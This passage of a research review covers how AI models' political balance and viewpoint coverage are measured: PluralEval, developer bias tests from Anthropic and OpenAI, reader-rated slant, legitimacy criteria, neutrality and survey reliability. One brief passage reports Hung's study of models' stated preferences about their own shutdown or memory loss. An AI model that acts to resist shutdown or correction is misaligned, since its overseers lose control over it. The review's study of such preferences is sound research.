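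An aspect can also combine opposite opinions. In one group of sentences about lists of books everyone should read, one reviewer enjoyed the book and another couldn't see why it was on the list, so a model that only praises the book could get credit for covering the critic's point. People also disagree more than the models do in their star ratings. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating with personas was 3.48, close to the human average of 3.52, but its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.70, compared with 1.30 for people.

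### Can models count and match viewpoints?

PluralEval relies on language models to decide when two passages express the same view. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability directly. It used 762 arguments for and against positions on 100 topics from Kialo, a debate website where users sort short arguments into pros and cons. GPT-4o then expanded each argument into five paragraphs in the style of Reddit comments.

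Twelve models and a human comparison group did three tasks. They counted the distinct opinions in a text made of several paragraphs, matched a paragraph to its original argument, and decided whether a mixed text leaned for or against the position.

| Task | GPT-4o | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count of opinions | 29.2% | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Match to the original argument | 74.8% | 85.4% | 90.6% |
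| Overall leaning of a mixed text | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.6% |

When models miscounted, they usually counted too many opinions. On the 47 texts that all twelve models got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% too low. In one text, eight paragraphs expressed only four opinions, and four of them restated the claim that schools harm students' mental health by enforcing conformity. Models tended to treat such differences in wording as differences in opinion. If a test's reference contains this error, an answer that misses one viewpoint will lose points for every version of it.

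When models matched a paragraph to the wrong argument, the two arguments were usually on the same side. For example, one paragraph said that trophy hunting pays for conservation and supports nearby communities. It came from the argument "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts", but models matched it to "Trophy hunting benefits local communities". The paragraph arguably makes both points. PluralEval's judge makes a similar mistake when it accepts a related opinion as a match.

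Models also had trouble with texts that concede a point before arguing the opposite, which made up 20 of the 34 mixed texts whose leaning every model misjudged. One group of paragraphs acknowledged the health risks of cannabis and then argued for legalization, but models often classified them as opposed to it. A judge with this weakness could credit an answer with a view that the answer mentions only to reject.

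The twelve models are now old, and current ones may make fewer of these errors. A more serious concern is that people gave the "correct" number of opinions less than half the time, and their average error, 1.01 opinions, was slightly larger than GPT-4o-mini's 0.94. The correct number is how many Kialo arguments the paragraphs came from, but GPT-4o often added details that could count as further opinions, so some of the supposed errors may be reasonable readings of the text.

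### How finely to divide the claims

If people can't agree on how many opinions a text contains, then a coverage score depends partly on how researchers separate one opinion from another. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) gives an example in which four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests the lasso and the swing. If each human response counts separately, the model covers 3/4 of them. If the two lasso responses are merged, the same model answer covers 2/3.

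The strictness of matching has an even larger effect. Yang and colleagues asked five models to invent uses for objects, which measures creativity rather than values, and divided the models' coverage by that of an equally large human sample. The ratio was 0.21 with a strict definition of a match and 0.60 with a loose one. It stayed below 1 at every setting and on all three of their tasks, so the finding that the models cover less than people is much more secure than any single figure.

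PluralEval would benefit from comparing models with a human sample of equal size. A second group of commenters on the same question would also miss some of the viewpoints in a thread, particularly if the software had divided them too finely. Without that comparison, a coverage of 50% could mean either that a model is narrow or that the list of viewpoints is unreasonably long. But the comparison doesn't settle how finely to divide the viewpoints, as the opposite rankings in the book reviews show.

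### Who is missing from online discussions

Another reviewer of PluralEval pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and differ ideologically from the general public. Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to Reddit, and noted that their method can use other sources. WildSCOPE is also in English. Many people read a forum without ever posting, and people who expect downvotes have a further reason to stay silent.

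Suppose that many older people think the man should lend his sister the car because their parents would have expected it, but none of them comments. Their view would then be missing from the reference, so a model would lose validity for including it and lose no coverage for leaving it out. Training a model on such scores would teach it to leave out the views of people who don't use Reddit.

As a partial remedy, Wu and Bodhwani propose keeping a separate list of viewpoints for each group instead of one list for everyone. Forum data rarely supports this, because most commenters don't state their age, income or religion. By contrast, OvertonBench's researchers know who their participants are but have data on only 60 questions.

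Another problem is that language models may have written some of the comments in recent discussions. Majer and colleagues used reviews from 2017 or earlier to rule this out, but text that old may be out of date on political questions such as immigration or trade.

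## Developers' tests of political balance, and which views count as legitimate

AI companies run their own tests of political balance. These mostly check whether a model treats two sides, liberal and conservative, alike. They don't start from a list of viewpoints that people hold, as OvertonBench and PluralEval do.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of even-handedness, which means treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Both prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposite political sides. The nine types of task include persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about what research supports a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the responses on three criteria:

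- even-handedness: whether the model helps with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence;
- opposing perspectives: whether a response acknowledges the other side, for example with a counterargument or a caveat;
- refusals: whether the model declines the request.

Suppose one prompt asks for an essay arguing that the Democrats have the better healthcare policy, and the other asks for the same essay about the Republicans. Three invented pairs of responses show how the criteria differ:

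| Essay for the Democrats | Essay for the Republicans | Equal treatment? | Opposing views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three detailed paragraphs | Three detailed paragraphs | Yes | In neither |
| Three detailed paragraphs and a reply to critics | Three detailed paragraphs and a reply to critics | Yes | In both |
| Three detailed paragraphs | Four bullet points and a warning that experts disagree | No | Only in the Republican essay |

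A model can therefore treat both sides equally without mentioning an opposing view. It can also mention opposing views unevenly, by adding caveats to only one side's essay. Anthropic found this fault more often in Claude Opus 4.8 than in its successor, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026.

The 2025 results show the same separation between the two measures:

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives |
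|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Grok 4 and Llama 4 are 30 points apart on even-handedness but only three apart on opposing perspectives. A higher score on opposing perspectives isn't always better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want a rebuttal in it.

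The companies' models weren't tested under entirely equal conditions. Claude ran with its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, which included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the results.

Newer Claude models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, only about 23 of the 1,350 pairs still fail, so the test can measure little further improvement. The rate of mentioning opposing views is further from its maximum. Anthropic found such mentions in 75.8% of Opus 5's responses on its consumer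 website, and in 59.5% of Opus 4.8's.

A Claude model assigned all these scores, and in the 2025 comparison Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded both its own responses and its competitors'. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of the 2025 responses, and GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. But graders who agree can be making the same mistakes. Some agreement also happens by chance, since two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Graders can also interpret the same instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

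### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In the prompts about the Mexican border, the user condemns "racist border militarization" in the charged liberal version, asks about security, humanitarian concerns and the economy in the neutral one, and calls immigration an invasion in the charged conservative one.

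GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, grades each response for five kinds of bias:

1. dismissing the user's political view;
2. amplifying the slant of the user's prompt;
3. presenting political opinions as the model's own;
4. covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one;
5. refusing a political question without a good reason.

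OpenAI's grader assesses each response by itself, whereas Anthropic's compares two, so the tests detect different faults. A model that stirs up angry liberals and angry conservatives equally could do well on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, but OpenAI's grader would mark down both responses. However, because OpenAI's grader assesses only one essay at a time, it can't detect when the model has written a better one for the opposing party.

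The scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. In their worst results, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score 0. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones.

Charged liberal prompts led to more bias than charged conservative ones, but the prompts aren't exact counterparts. The mildly liberal border prompt is about why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the mildly conservative one is about the costs of an open border. Some of the difference in bias may therefore come from the topics of the questions rather than their political direction.

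OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses must be higher. If one response in 200 were political, for example, that rate could be as high as 2%.

### Slant as readers perceive it

Hall (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*, objects to companies using their own models as graders because a model may fail to detect a bias that it shares, and because the public has little reason to trust a company's verdict on its own product. Hall, a political economist at Stanford who is also a paid adviser to Meta, adds that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models classifying news articles often labeled neutral ones as left-leaning, and correctly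 identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. This is only indirect evidence against the companies' graders, which compare two essays instead of classifying a single article.

Model Slant, a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall, used people as judges instead. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics without knowing which model wrote which answer. Both Democrats and Republicans judged that nearly all the models favored Democratic views.

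Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, and the second most in xAI's. On whether to abolish the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw its answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and better. A Google model, for example, gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

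The researchers repeated the study with the major models available in late summer 2025. Hall reports that this time people rated xAI's Grok as the most left-leaning, and that Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable slant. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, but the two results are compatible because a model can argue equally well for either party on request and still lean toward one when the user doesn't specify a side. Anthropic's prompts mostly tell the model which side to take or approach the topic from one side, while Model Slant uses open questions.

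Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that people had judged unslanted. This may be partly because people call answers they like unslanted. The experiment with neutral instructions is better evidence because the researchers changed the answers.

Perceived slant also depends on the readers. An argument for public health insurance may sound left-wing to Americans and ordinary to Britons. Readers can also mistake an accurate statement for a partisan one, although Model Slant reduces this problem by focusing on questions about values. OvertonBench's data are too limited to establish how perceived slant relates to coverage.

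### Questions with five or six positions

A two-sided test works best when a question has two answers, but people hold more than two positions on the death penalty. Some would abolish it because they believe the government should never kill, and others because courts convict innocent people. Still others would suspend executions until trials are fairer, let each state decide, keep the penalty only for the worst murders, or use it more often.

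Suppose a model writes equally good essays for abolishing the death penalty on moral grounds and for keeping it for the worst murders. It gets full marks for even-handedness but has covered only two of the six positions. Someone who wants to suspend executions may not find their view in either essay. This problem is common, since participants in OvertonBench formed almost ten groups on the average political question.

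Adding more pairs would only partly help. With six positions, a developer could test all 15 possible pairs. But a prompt for a case for suspending executions already names the position. The test would show that the model can argue for this position when told to, which is close to steerable pluralism. It wouldn't show whether the model mentions the position to someone who hasn't thought of it, as Overton pluralism requires.

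A left–right scale also hides differences within each side. A voter may want lower taxes and more immigration, and a model may lean left on cultural questions but not on economic ones. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude from their audit that single-axis tests are insufficient.

### Testing the two criteria for legitimacy

A longer list of positions needs a rule for which positions to include. OpenAI's test penalizes one-sided coverage only where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints, but OpenAI doesn't define "legitimate". Anthropic wants Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, which raises the question of whose consensus counts. Sorensen and colleagues accept a viewpoint if it has either suggestive but inconclusive evidence or wide support. Three invented cases show problems with these criteria.

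| Viewpoint | Inconclusive evidence? | Wide support? | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism (40% agree) | No, the evidence is strongly against it | Yes | Yes |
| All war is wrong, even in self-defense (1% agree) | Depends on whether moral arguments count as evidence | No | Unclear |
| A religious minority should not be allowed to vote (30% agree) | Depends on whether moral arguments count as evidence | Yes | Yes |

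The vaccine claim qualifies only because it is popular. A model that presents it as one of two reasonable opinions creates false balance. A mild rule requiring factual claims to pass the evidence test would exclude it. The model could still report that many people believe the claim and explain why it's wrong. But people who believe it would probably rate that answer poorly, so correcting them could reduce the model's coverage on OvertonBench.

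A model that is too cautious about judging can also produce false balance. Hall recalls that in February 2024, Gemini did not judge whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and left the answer to each individual. Google quickly fixed the response.

The pacifist's view fails the popularity test, and the evidence test doesn't clearly apply to it, because no experiment can establish whether killing in self-defense is wrong. If moral arguments count as evidence, almost any view with a serious argument behind it passes, but if only facts count, no purely moral view can pass, and one held by a minority fails both tests. Popularity is also a poor guide to moral merit, as opponents of slavery were once a minority in many societies.

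Even a rule that admitted all sincere moral views would need a way to find them. If 1% of people are pacifists, a random panel of 60, about the number who answered each OvertonBench question, has only a 45% chance of including one (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Among Quakers, pacifism would be easy to find and might pass the popularity test, so whether a view counts can depend on which people are used as the reference.

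The proposal to take away a minority's vote qualifies as legitimate if enough people support it. Adding a third condition, that a legitimate viewpoint must grant others the same basic rights, would exclude the proposal, but people disagree about which rights are basic and who has them. In the abortion debate, one side accuses the other of denying a woman's right to control her body, and the other says abortion denies a fetus's right to life. A strict version of the condition could exclude either side, depending on who applies it.

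In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 opinion questions and decided that a model should answer them directly, without balancing viewpoints. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of the questions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8% and avoided another 16.7%. Balancing viewpoints on slavery is indefensible, but the declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, about which people can reasonably disagree.

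### Who decides

Experts are the best judges of factual claims. They can establish that vaccines don't cause autism, but their knowledge gives them no special authority to decide whether the state should make vaccination compulsory. The line between factual questions and value questions can itself be controversial. Hall warns against letting experts impose one standard of evidence on every model, and would rather have each company explain how it resolves such questions.

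Surveying a sample of the public can show which views people hold and which answers they find slanted. Hall suggests basing a model's default outlook on the judgments of the American people. This would give the public a voice in a decision that a few executives now make, but it wouldn't protect minority views such as pacifism or keep out false claims about vaccines. It would also apply American opinion to users in other countries.

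Developers currently make most of the decisions in these tests. They choose the topics and write the grading instructions, and OpenAI also writes the reference answers. They can act quickly when a model gives an absurd answer, but they have commercial and political interests in the outcome. Publishing the rules, as Anthropic did with its prompts and grading instructions, lets others find and dispute questionable choices.

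Leaving the decision to users respects their freedom, and Anthropic already lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values. But a user who chooses a model that shares their views may never see a good argument against them. PluralEval found that models left out opposing views once a user had stated a belief.

These groups could divide the work. Experts could assess factual claims, people sampled from several countries could supply the viewpoints, and developers could publish a minimum level of support and a rule about rights. Users could then choose between a short answer and a full overview. Small moral minorities would still need separate attention, such as interviews with their members.

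### Is neutrality possible, and is it worth pursuing?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no one can fully achieve it. Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, held by moderates. Neutrality also expresses values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone accepts. No one can confirm that an answer is neutral either, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. There are also technical obstacles, because training data and human raters are biased, and a model that is neutral on average can still give one user a slanted answer by chance.

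The argument about the midpoint is a sound objection to a model that always recommends a compromise. It is a weaker one to a model that describes several positions and recommends none, although such a model still has to select which positions to include and in what order. The argument about tolerance shows that neutrality can't extend to every outlook, but a developer who accepts this can still treat Democrats and Republicans alike.

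Fisher and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | Users get frustrated, and the facts can imply a view |
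| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Long answers and false balance |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model responds alike whoever asks and whichever side the topic concerns | It ignores individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's leaning | It reinforces what users already believe |
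| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Contradictory answers and possible misinformation |

A developer can't use all eight at once. For example, uniform neutrality requires giving a liberal and a conservative the same answer, while reflective neutrality requires giving them different ones. Anthropic's paired prompts come closest to measuring uniform neutrality, and OpenAI's rule against one-sided coverage comes closest to reasonable pluralism.

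The case for pursuing neutrality rests on respect for people's freedom to form their own opinions and on uncertainty about which opinions are right. It is especially strong for a widely used assistant. Hall and his coauthors estimate that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics. Newspaper readers can often recognize a paper's politics and buy another, but an assistant's leaning is harder to see. Disclosing it may not be enough. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias. Competition would help if the models leaned in different directions, but Model Slant found nearly all of them leaning the same way. A developer can accept this case without believing that all political views are equally good, as long as it accepts that it shouldn't use its reach to settle questions on which citizens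 reasonably disagree.

Critics reply that neutrality favors the status quo, because an answer that treats current policy and a proposed reform as equally good gives nobody a reason to change anything. Some people also want a model to have opinions, and Fisher and colleagues cite studies in which users preferred models that reinforced their own views. Hall, however, found that people of all parties rate unslanted answers more highly. These results may conflict because the studies asked different questions and asked them in different ways.

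From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall writes that many people believe broadcasters often responded by avoiding controversial subjects. A developer that only penalized one-sided answers could likewise end up with a model that avoids politics, so it makes sense that Anthropic and OpenAI also measure refusals.

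## Telling real variety from random variation in model answers

Suppose two models each answer "yes" half the time when asked whether a city should close more streets to cars. The first does so however the question is laid out. The second answers "yes" whenever "yes" is the first option and "no" whenever it is the second, so its even split comes entirely from the layout. A third model might react to the wording instead. To tell them apart, a researcher can ask the question in two wordings, list the options in both orders, and repeat each version 100 times:

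| Version of the question | Model 1: "yes" | Model 2: "yes" | Model 3: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should the city…?", "yes" first | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| "Should the city…?", "no" first | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| "Do you favor…?", "yes" first | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| "Do you favor…?", "no" first | 50 | 0 | 20 |

Each model answers "yes" 200 times out of 400, but Model 2's answers change when the options are reordered, and Model 3's change when the question is paraphrased. Repeating the same prompt shows how much the answers vary from run to run.

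The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation that lies between conditions and not between repeats of the same condition:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

For yes/no answers, the variance within a condition is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of "yes". For Model 3 this is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its rates of 0.8 and 0.2 are each 0.3 from the average, so the variance between conditions is 0.3² = 0.09, and the ICC is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36. The ICC is 0 for Model 1 and 1 for Model 2.

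A high ICC is a bad sign here because the four versions mean the same thing, but it's a good sign when the conditions ought to produce different answers, as when a model simulates different people. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered two survey questions ten times for each of 340 respondents. The ICC was 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The last two models therefore gave nearly the same answer for the same person every time, but the ICC doesn't measure whether the real person answered that way. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that agreement between runs also applies only to the prompt and model tested, so a researcher who never reordered the options would find Model 2 perfectly consistent.

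Even Model 1 may not reflect a division of opinion. Wu and Bodhwani note that an evenly spread prediction can come from real disagreement or from mere uncertainty. Asking about other topics helps to distinguish the two, because a model that is only guessing splits evenly on every question, including those on which people agree.

### Option order and forced choices

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found that many models guess. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and read the answers from token probabilities. All the models favored the option labeled "A", so the researchers averaged the results over many different option orders to cancel out this preference.

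After this correction, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question. They split about evenly on whether they were male or female, as Americans do, but also on whether they had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer "no". Post-trained models varied more from question to question but were still closer overall to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4, the model most similar to the American population, was closer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

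These questions ask for facts about the respondent, and a model has no sex or health insurance, so an even split could be a sensible reply. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related pattern in the polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, where models appeared to best match the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread. In the OpinionQA polls, people over 65 and widowed people have the least even answers of any age group or marital status. They are also among the groups that models represented worst in the OpinionQA study, which may reflect agreement within these groups more than the models' leanings.

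A second criticism concerned questions that don't let a model decline to take a side. The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. It places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to force a choice.

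Without a prompt that forced them to choose, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never picked an option, and the model that picked one most often did so 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 responses that didn't pick an option, 63% argued for both sides and only 6% refused to answer. Forcing a choice had removed these two-sided answers.

The choices also depended on how the prompt was worded. Across ten paraphrases such as "What is your view" and "What is your opinion", GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral 7B to 14. A model's most extreme results were farther apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's on the same test. Still, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, so the direction of their political leaning was more stable than its strength.

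Röttger and colleagues then asked the two models to express an opinion in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition. Random errors would cause switches in both directions, so at least one of the formats must be biased, perhaps toward agreeing in multiple choice or toward disagreeing in free text.

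### Three assumptions about cultural alignment

A model has cultural alignment with a country to the extent that its answers reflect common beliefs there. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind attempts to measure this with surveys:

- **stability:** the result belongs to the model and survives changes in the test that don't affect its meaning;
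- **extrapolability:** a match with a culture on a few issues predicts a match on others;
- **steerability:** a prompt can reliably make a model express the views of a particular culture.

The study used five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The main experiments averaged three runs at temperature 0, which leaves little room for chance in wording.

Khan and colleagues first tested whether models' answers were stable, using 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with answers from 15 countries. They varied whether the answer scale ran from "not at all important" to "very important" or the reverse, and whether the models answered with a number or in words. Both changes had significant effects on every model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effects often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Reversing the scale could therefore change which country a model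 appears to resemble.

This comparison is demanding because national averages lie close together even when people within each country disagree widely. The experiment shows that the effect of layout is large compared with the differences the survey is meant to detect. People's answers also depend somewhat on how a question is presented, but the researchers did not reverse the scale for human respondents, so the experiment does not show how much steadier people would be than models.

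In the second experiment, Khan and colleagues looked for preferences in hiring decisions instead of asking the models about values directly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite ends of psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. The five models then rated 100 pairs of letters for each dimension. The researchers varied four features of the task: whether the model compared two letters or rated each separately, the number of points on the scale, whether it gave reasons first, and whether it acted as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

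That makes 24 combinations of a change and a dimension. The change had a significant effect in 14 of them, compared with about one expected by chance. The effects varied greatly in size. Asking for reasons had an effect of 0.770 on ratings of long- and short-term orientation but only 0.015 on ratings of power distance (acceptance of hierarchy). Some of these changes are more substantial than reversing a scale. A career coach and a hiring manager might reasonably want different things from a letter, and a model that writes out its reasons has more text to base its rating on.

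**Extrapolability.** The models next answered Hofstede's 24-question survey as residents of 65 countries, with 13 countries assigned to each model. Software grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. Agreement was near chance with one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 as more were included. Some of this rise is inevitable, because the smaller set becomes almost the same as the full one.

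In the human data, too, a country's score on individualism doesn't reliably predict its other scores. The experiment therefore shows a fault in studies that extrapolate from a few issues, not a peculiarity of language models. Testing a model on a few issues is a poor way to judge its cultural alignment, just as it would be a poor way to judge a country's culture.

Khan and colleagues also tested steerability by having the models answer the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries. They measured how far the models' answers were from the human ones and divided this by how far the countries were from one another. The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt from an earlier study and 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimized using half of the questions and their human answers. Even the best single model had a ratio of 1.38, and a ratio above 1 means that another country's real answers were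 a better guide to a country's views than the model's imitation.

However, the ratio makes the models look less human than they are. GlobalOpinionQA contains national results, and a single respondent is usually much further from a national average than two national averages are from each other. Suppose that two countries' averages are typically 0.16 apart and that individuals vary around their own country's average with a standard deviation of 0.3. A real citizen would then be about √(0.3² + 0.16²) = 0.34 from another country's average, a ratio of about 2. On these assumptions, the optimized prompt's ratio of 1.94 is about what interviewing one person would give, but individual variation would not explain the ratio of 6.14.

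### What a neutral option changes

Khan and colleagues also reexamined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The claim came from forced choices between saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare every pair among 11 countries, in both orders. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison, so every country scored exactly 0.50.

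The ranking could still be meaningful, because a neutral option can conceal a weak preference, especially in a model trained to treat people equally. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had calculated exchange rates between lives. The experiment does show that GPT-4o ranks nationalities only when it has no neutral option.

The later paper *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that forced choices do contain some information. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, matters more, and allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". The models gave these neutral answers, which a forced choice would have turned into preferences, in 48 to 100% of comparisons.

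Mahajan and colleagues then compared the value ranking from the remaining, decisive answers with the ranking from the models' forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both rankings came from forced choices, and about 0.7 when the model could decline to rank two values in the abstract. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decisive answers remained. A neutral option thus removes preferences that the forced-choice format created, but offering it in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas may leave too little to measure.

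### When averaging over many wordings works

Defenders of these surveys can reply that one wording is only a small sample. Pollsters don't judge a country by one respondent, and researchers needn't judge a model by one prompt. If each wording pushes the answer in a different direction, the errors cancel out and the model's underlying tendency remains. The number of wordings this takes depends on how large the tendency is compared with the errors:

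$$R_n = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{tendency}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{tendency}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wording}}/n}$$

*R* is the reliability, from 0 to 1, of an average over *n* wordings. If the tendency and the wording contribute equally to the variance, reliability is 0.5 with one wording and 0.8 with four.

There is good evidence that repeating a question with different wordings and both answer orders can reveal consistent preferences. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of names, numbers or invented cities, using 50 paraphrases and both orders. Order still affected the answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time. When both orders counted equally, clear preferences emerged. All five models preferred the larger of two numbers in 70 to 79% of comparisons,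 and they favored names popular among babies in 2020. The wording could strengthen or weaken a preference, often for no reason the researchers could identify.

Averaging over questions also reduces the effect of random variation. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that when 50 models received the same three questionnaire items twice in identical prompts, only 70.5% of the answers matched exactly. Yet the models' average scores on 35 other repeated items correlated at 0.915. This is one reason an overall political leaning is easier to measure than a position on a single issue.

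Several studies find that such a leaning persists when the method changes. According to *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), the audit of 26 models by Sakhawat and colleagues put 96.3% of placements in the left-libertarian quadrant, and differences between models explained more than 90% of the variance when the wording changed. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) used free text instead of multiple-choice questions, measuring which arguments eight models mention, which they put first and which they develop at length. All three measures placed every model in the same quadrant, although Grok 4 was close to the baseline on economic issues.

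Other preferences would take an impractical number of question versions to measure reliably. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) measured models' preferences about 15 outcomes that affect their own welfare, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations. The study used five very different formats, including a choice between two outcomes, a request for an exchange rate and a prediction of the model's own next choice. Only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's was common to the formats. The other 87.6% depended on the format. In simulated datasets where format had no such effect, that share exceeded 36.5% only one time in twenty. The average of all five formats had a reliability of 0.348, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. The result is based on five models, because three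 of the original eight, including Claude, gave too few usable answers.

Hung's result and the political audits are compatible. A political score combines dozens of answers into one or two numbers, while Hung compared how each model ranked individual outcomes. Hung's formats also differ from each other far more than paraphrases do, and the formats may not measure the same thing. The effect of changing the instructions also depends on the type of task. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), five versions of the instructions changed scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3% of their average, but decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5%.

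Averaging across wordings cannot remove an error they all share. If multiple-choice questions make a model more likely to agree, 50 multiple-choice paraphrases will all contain that bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Using more items, wordings and repeats reduces the error that each of these introduces, but the effects of the temperature, model and scoring method remain unless researchers vary those too.

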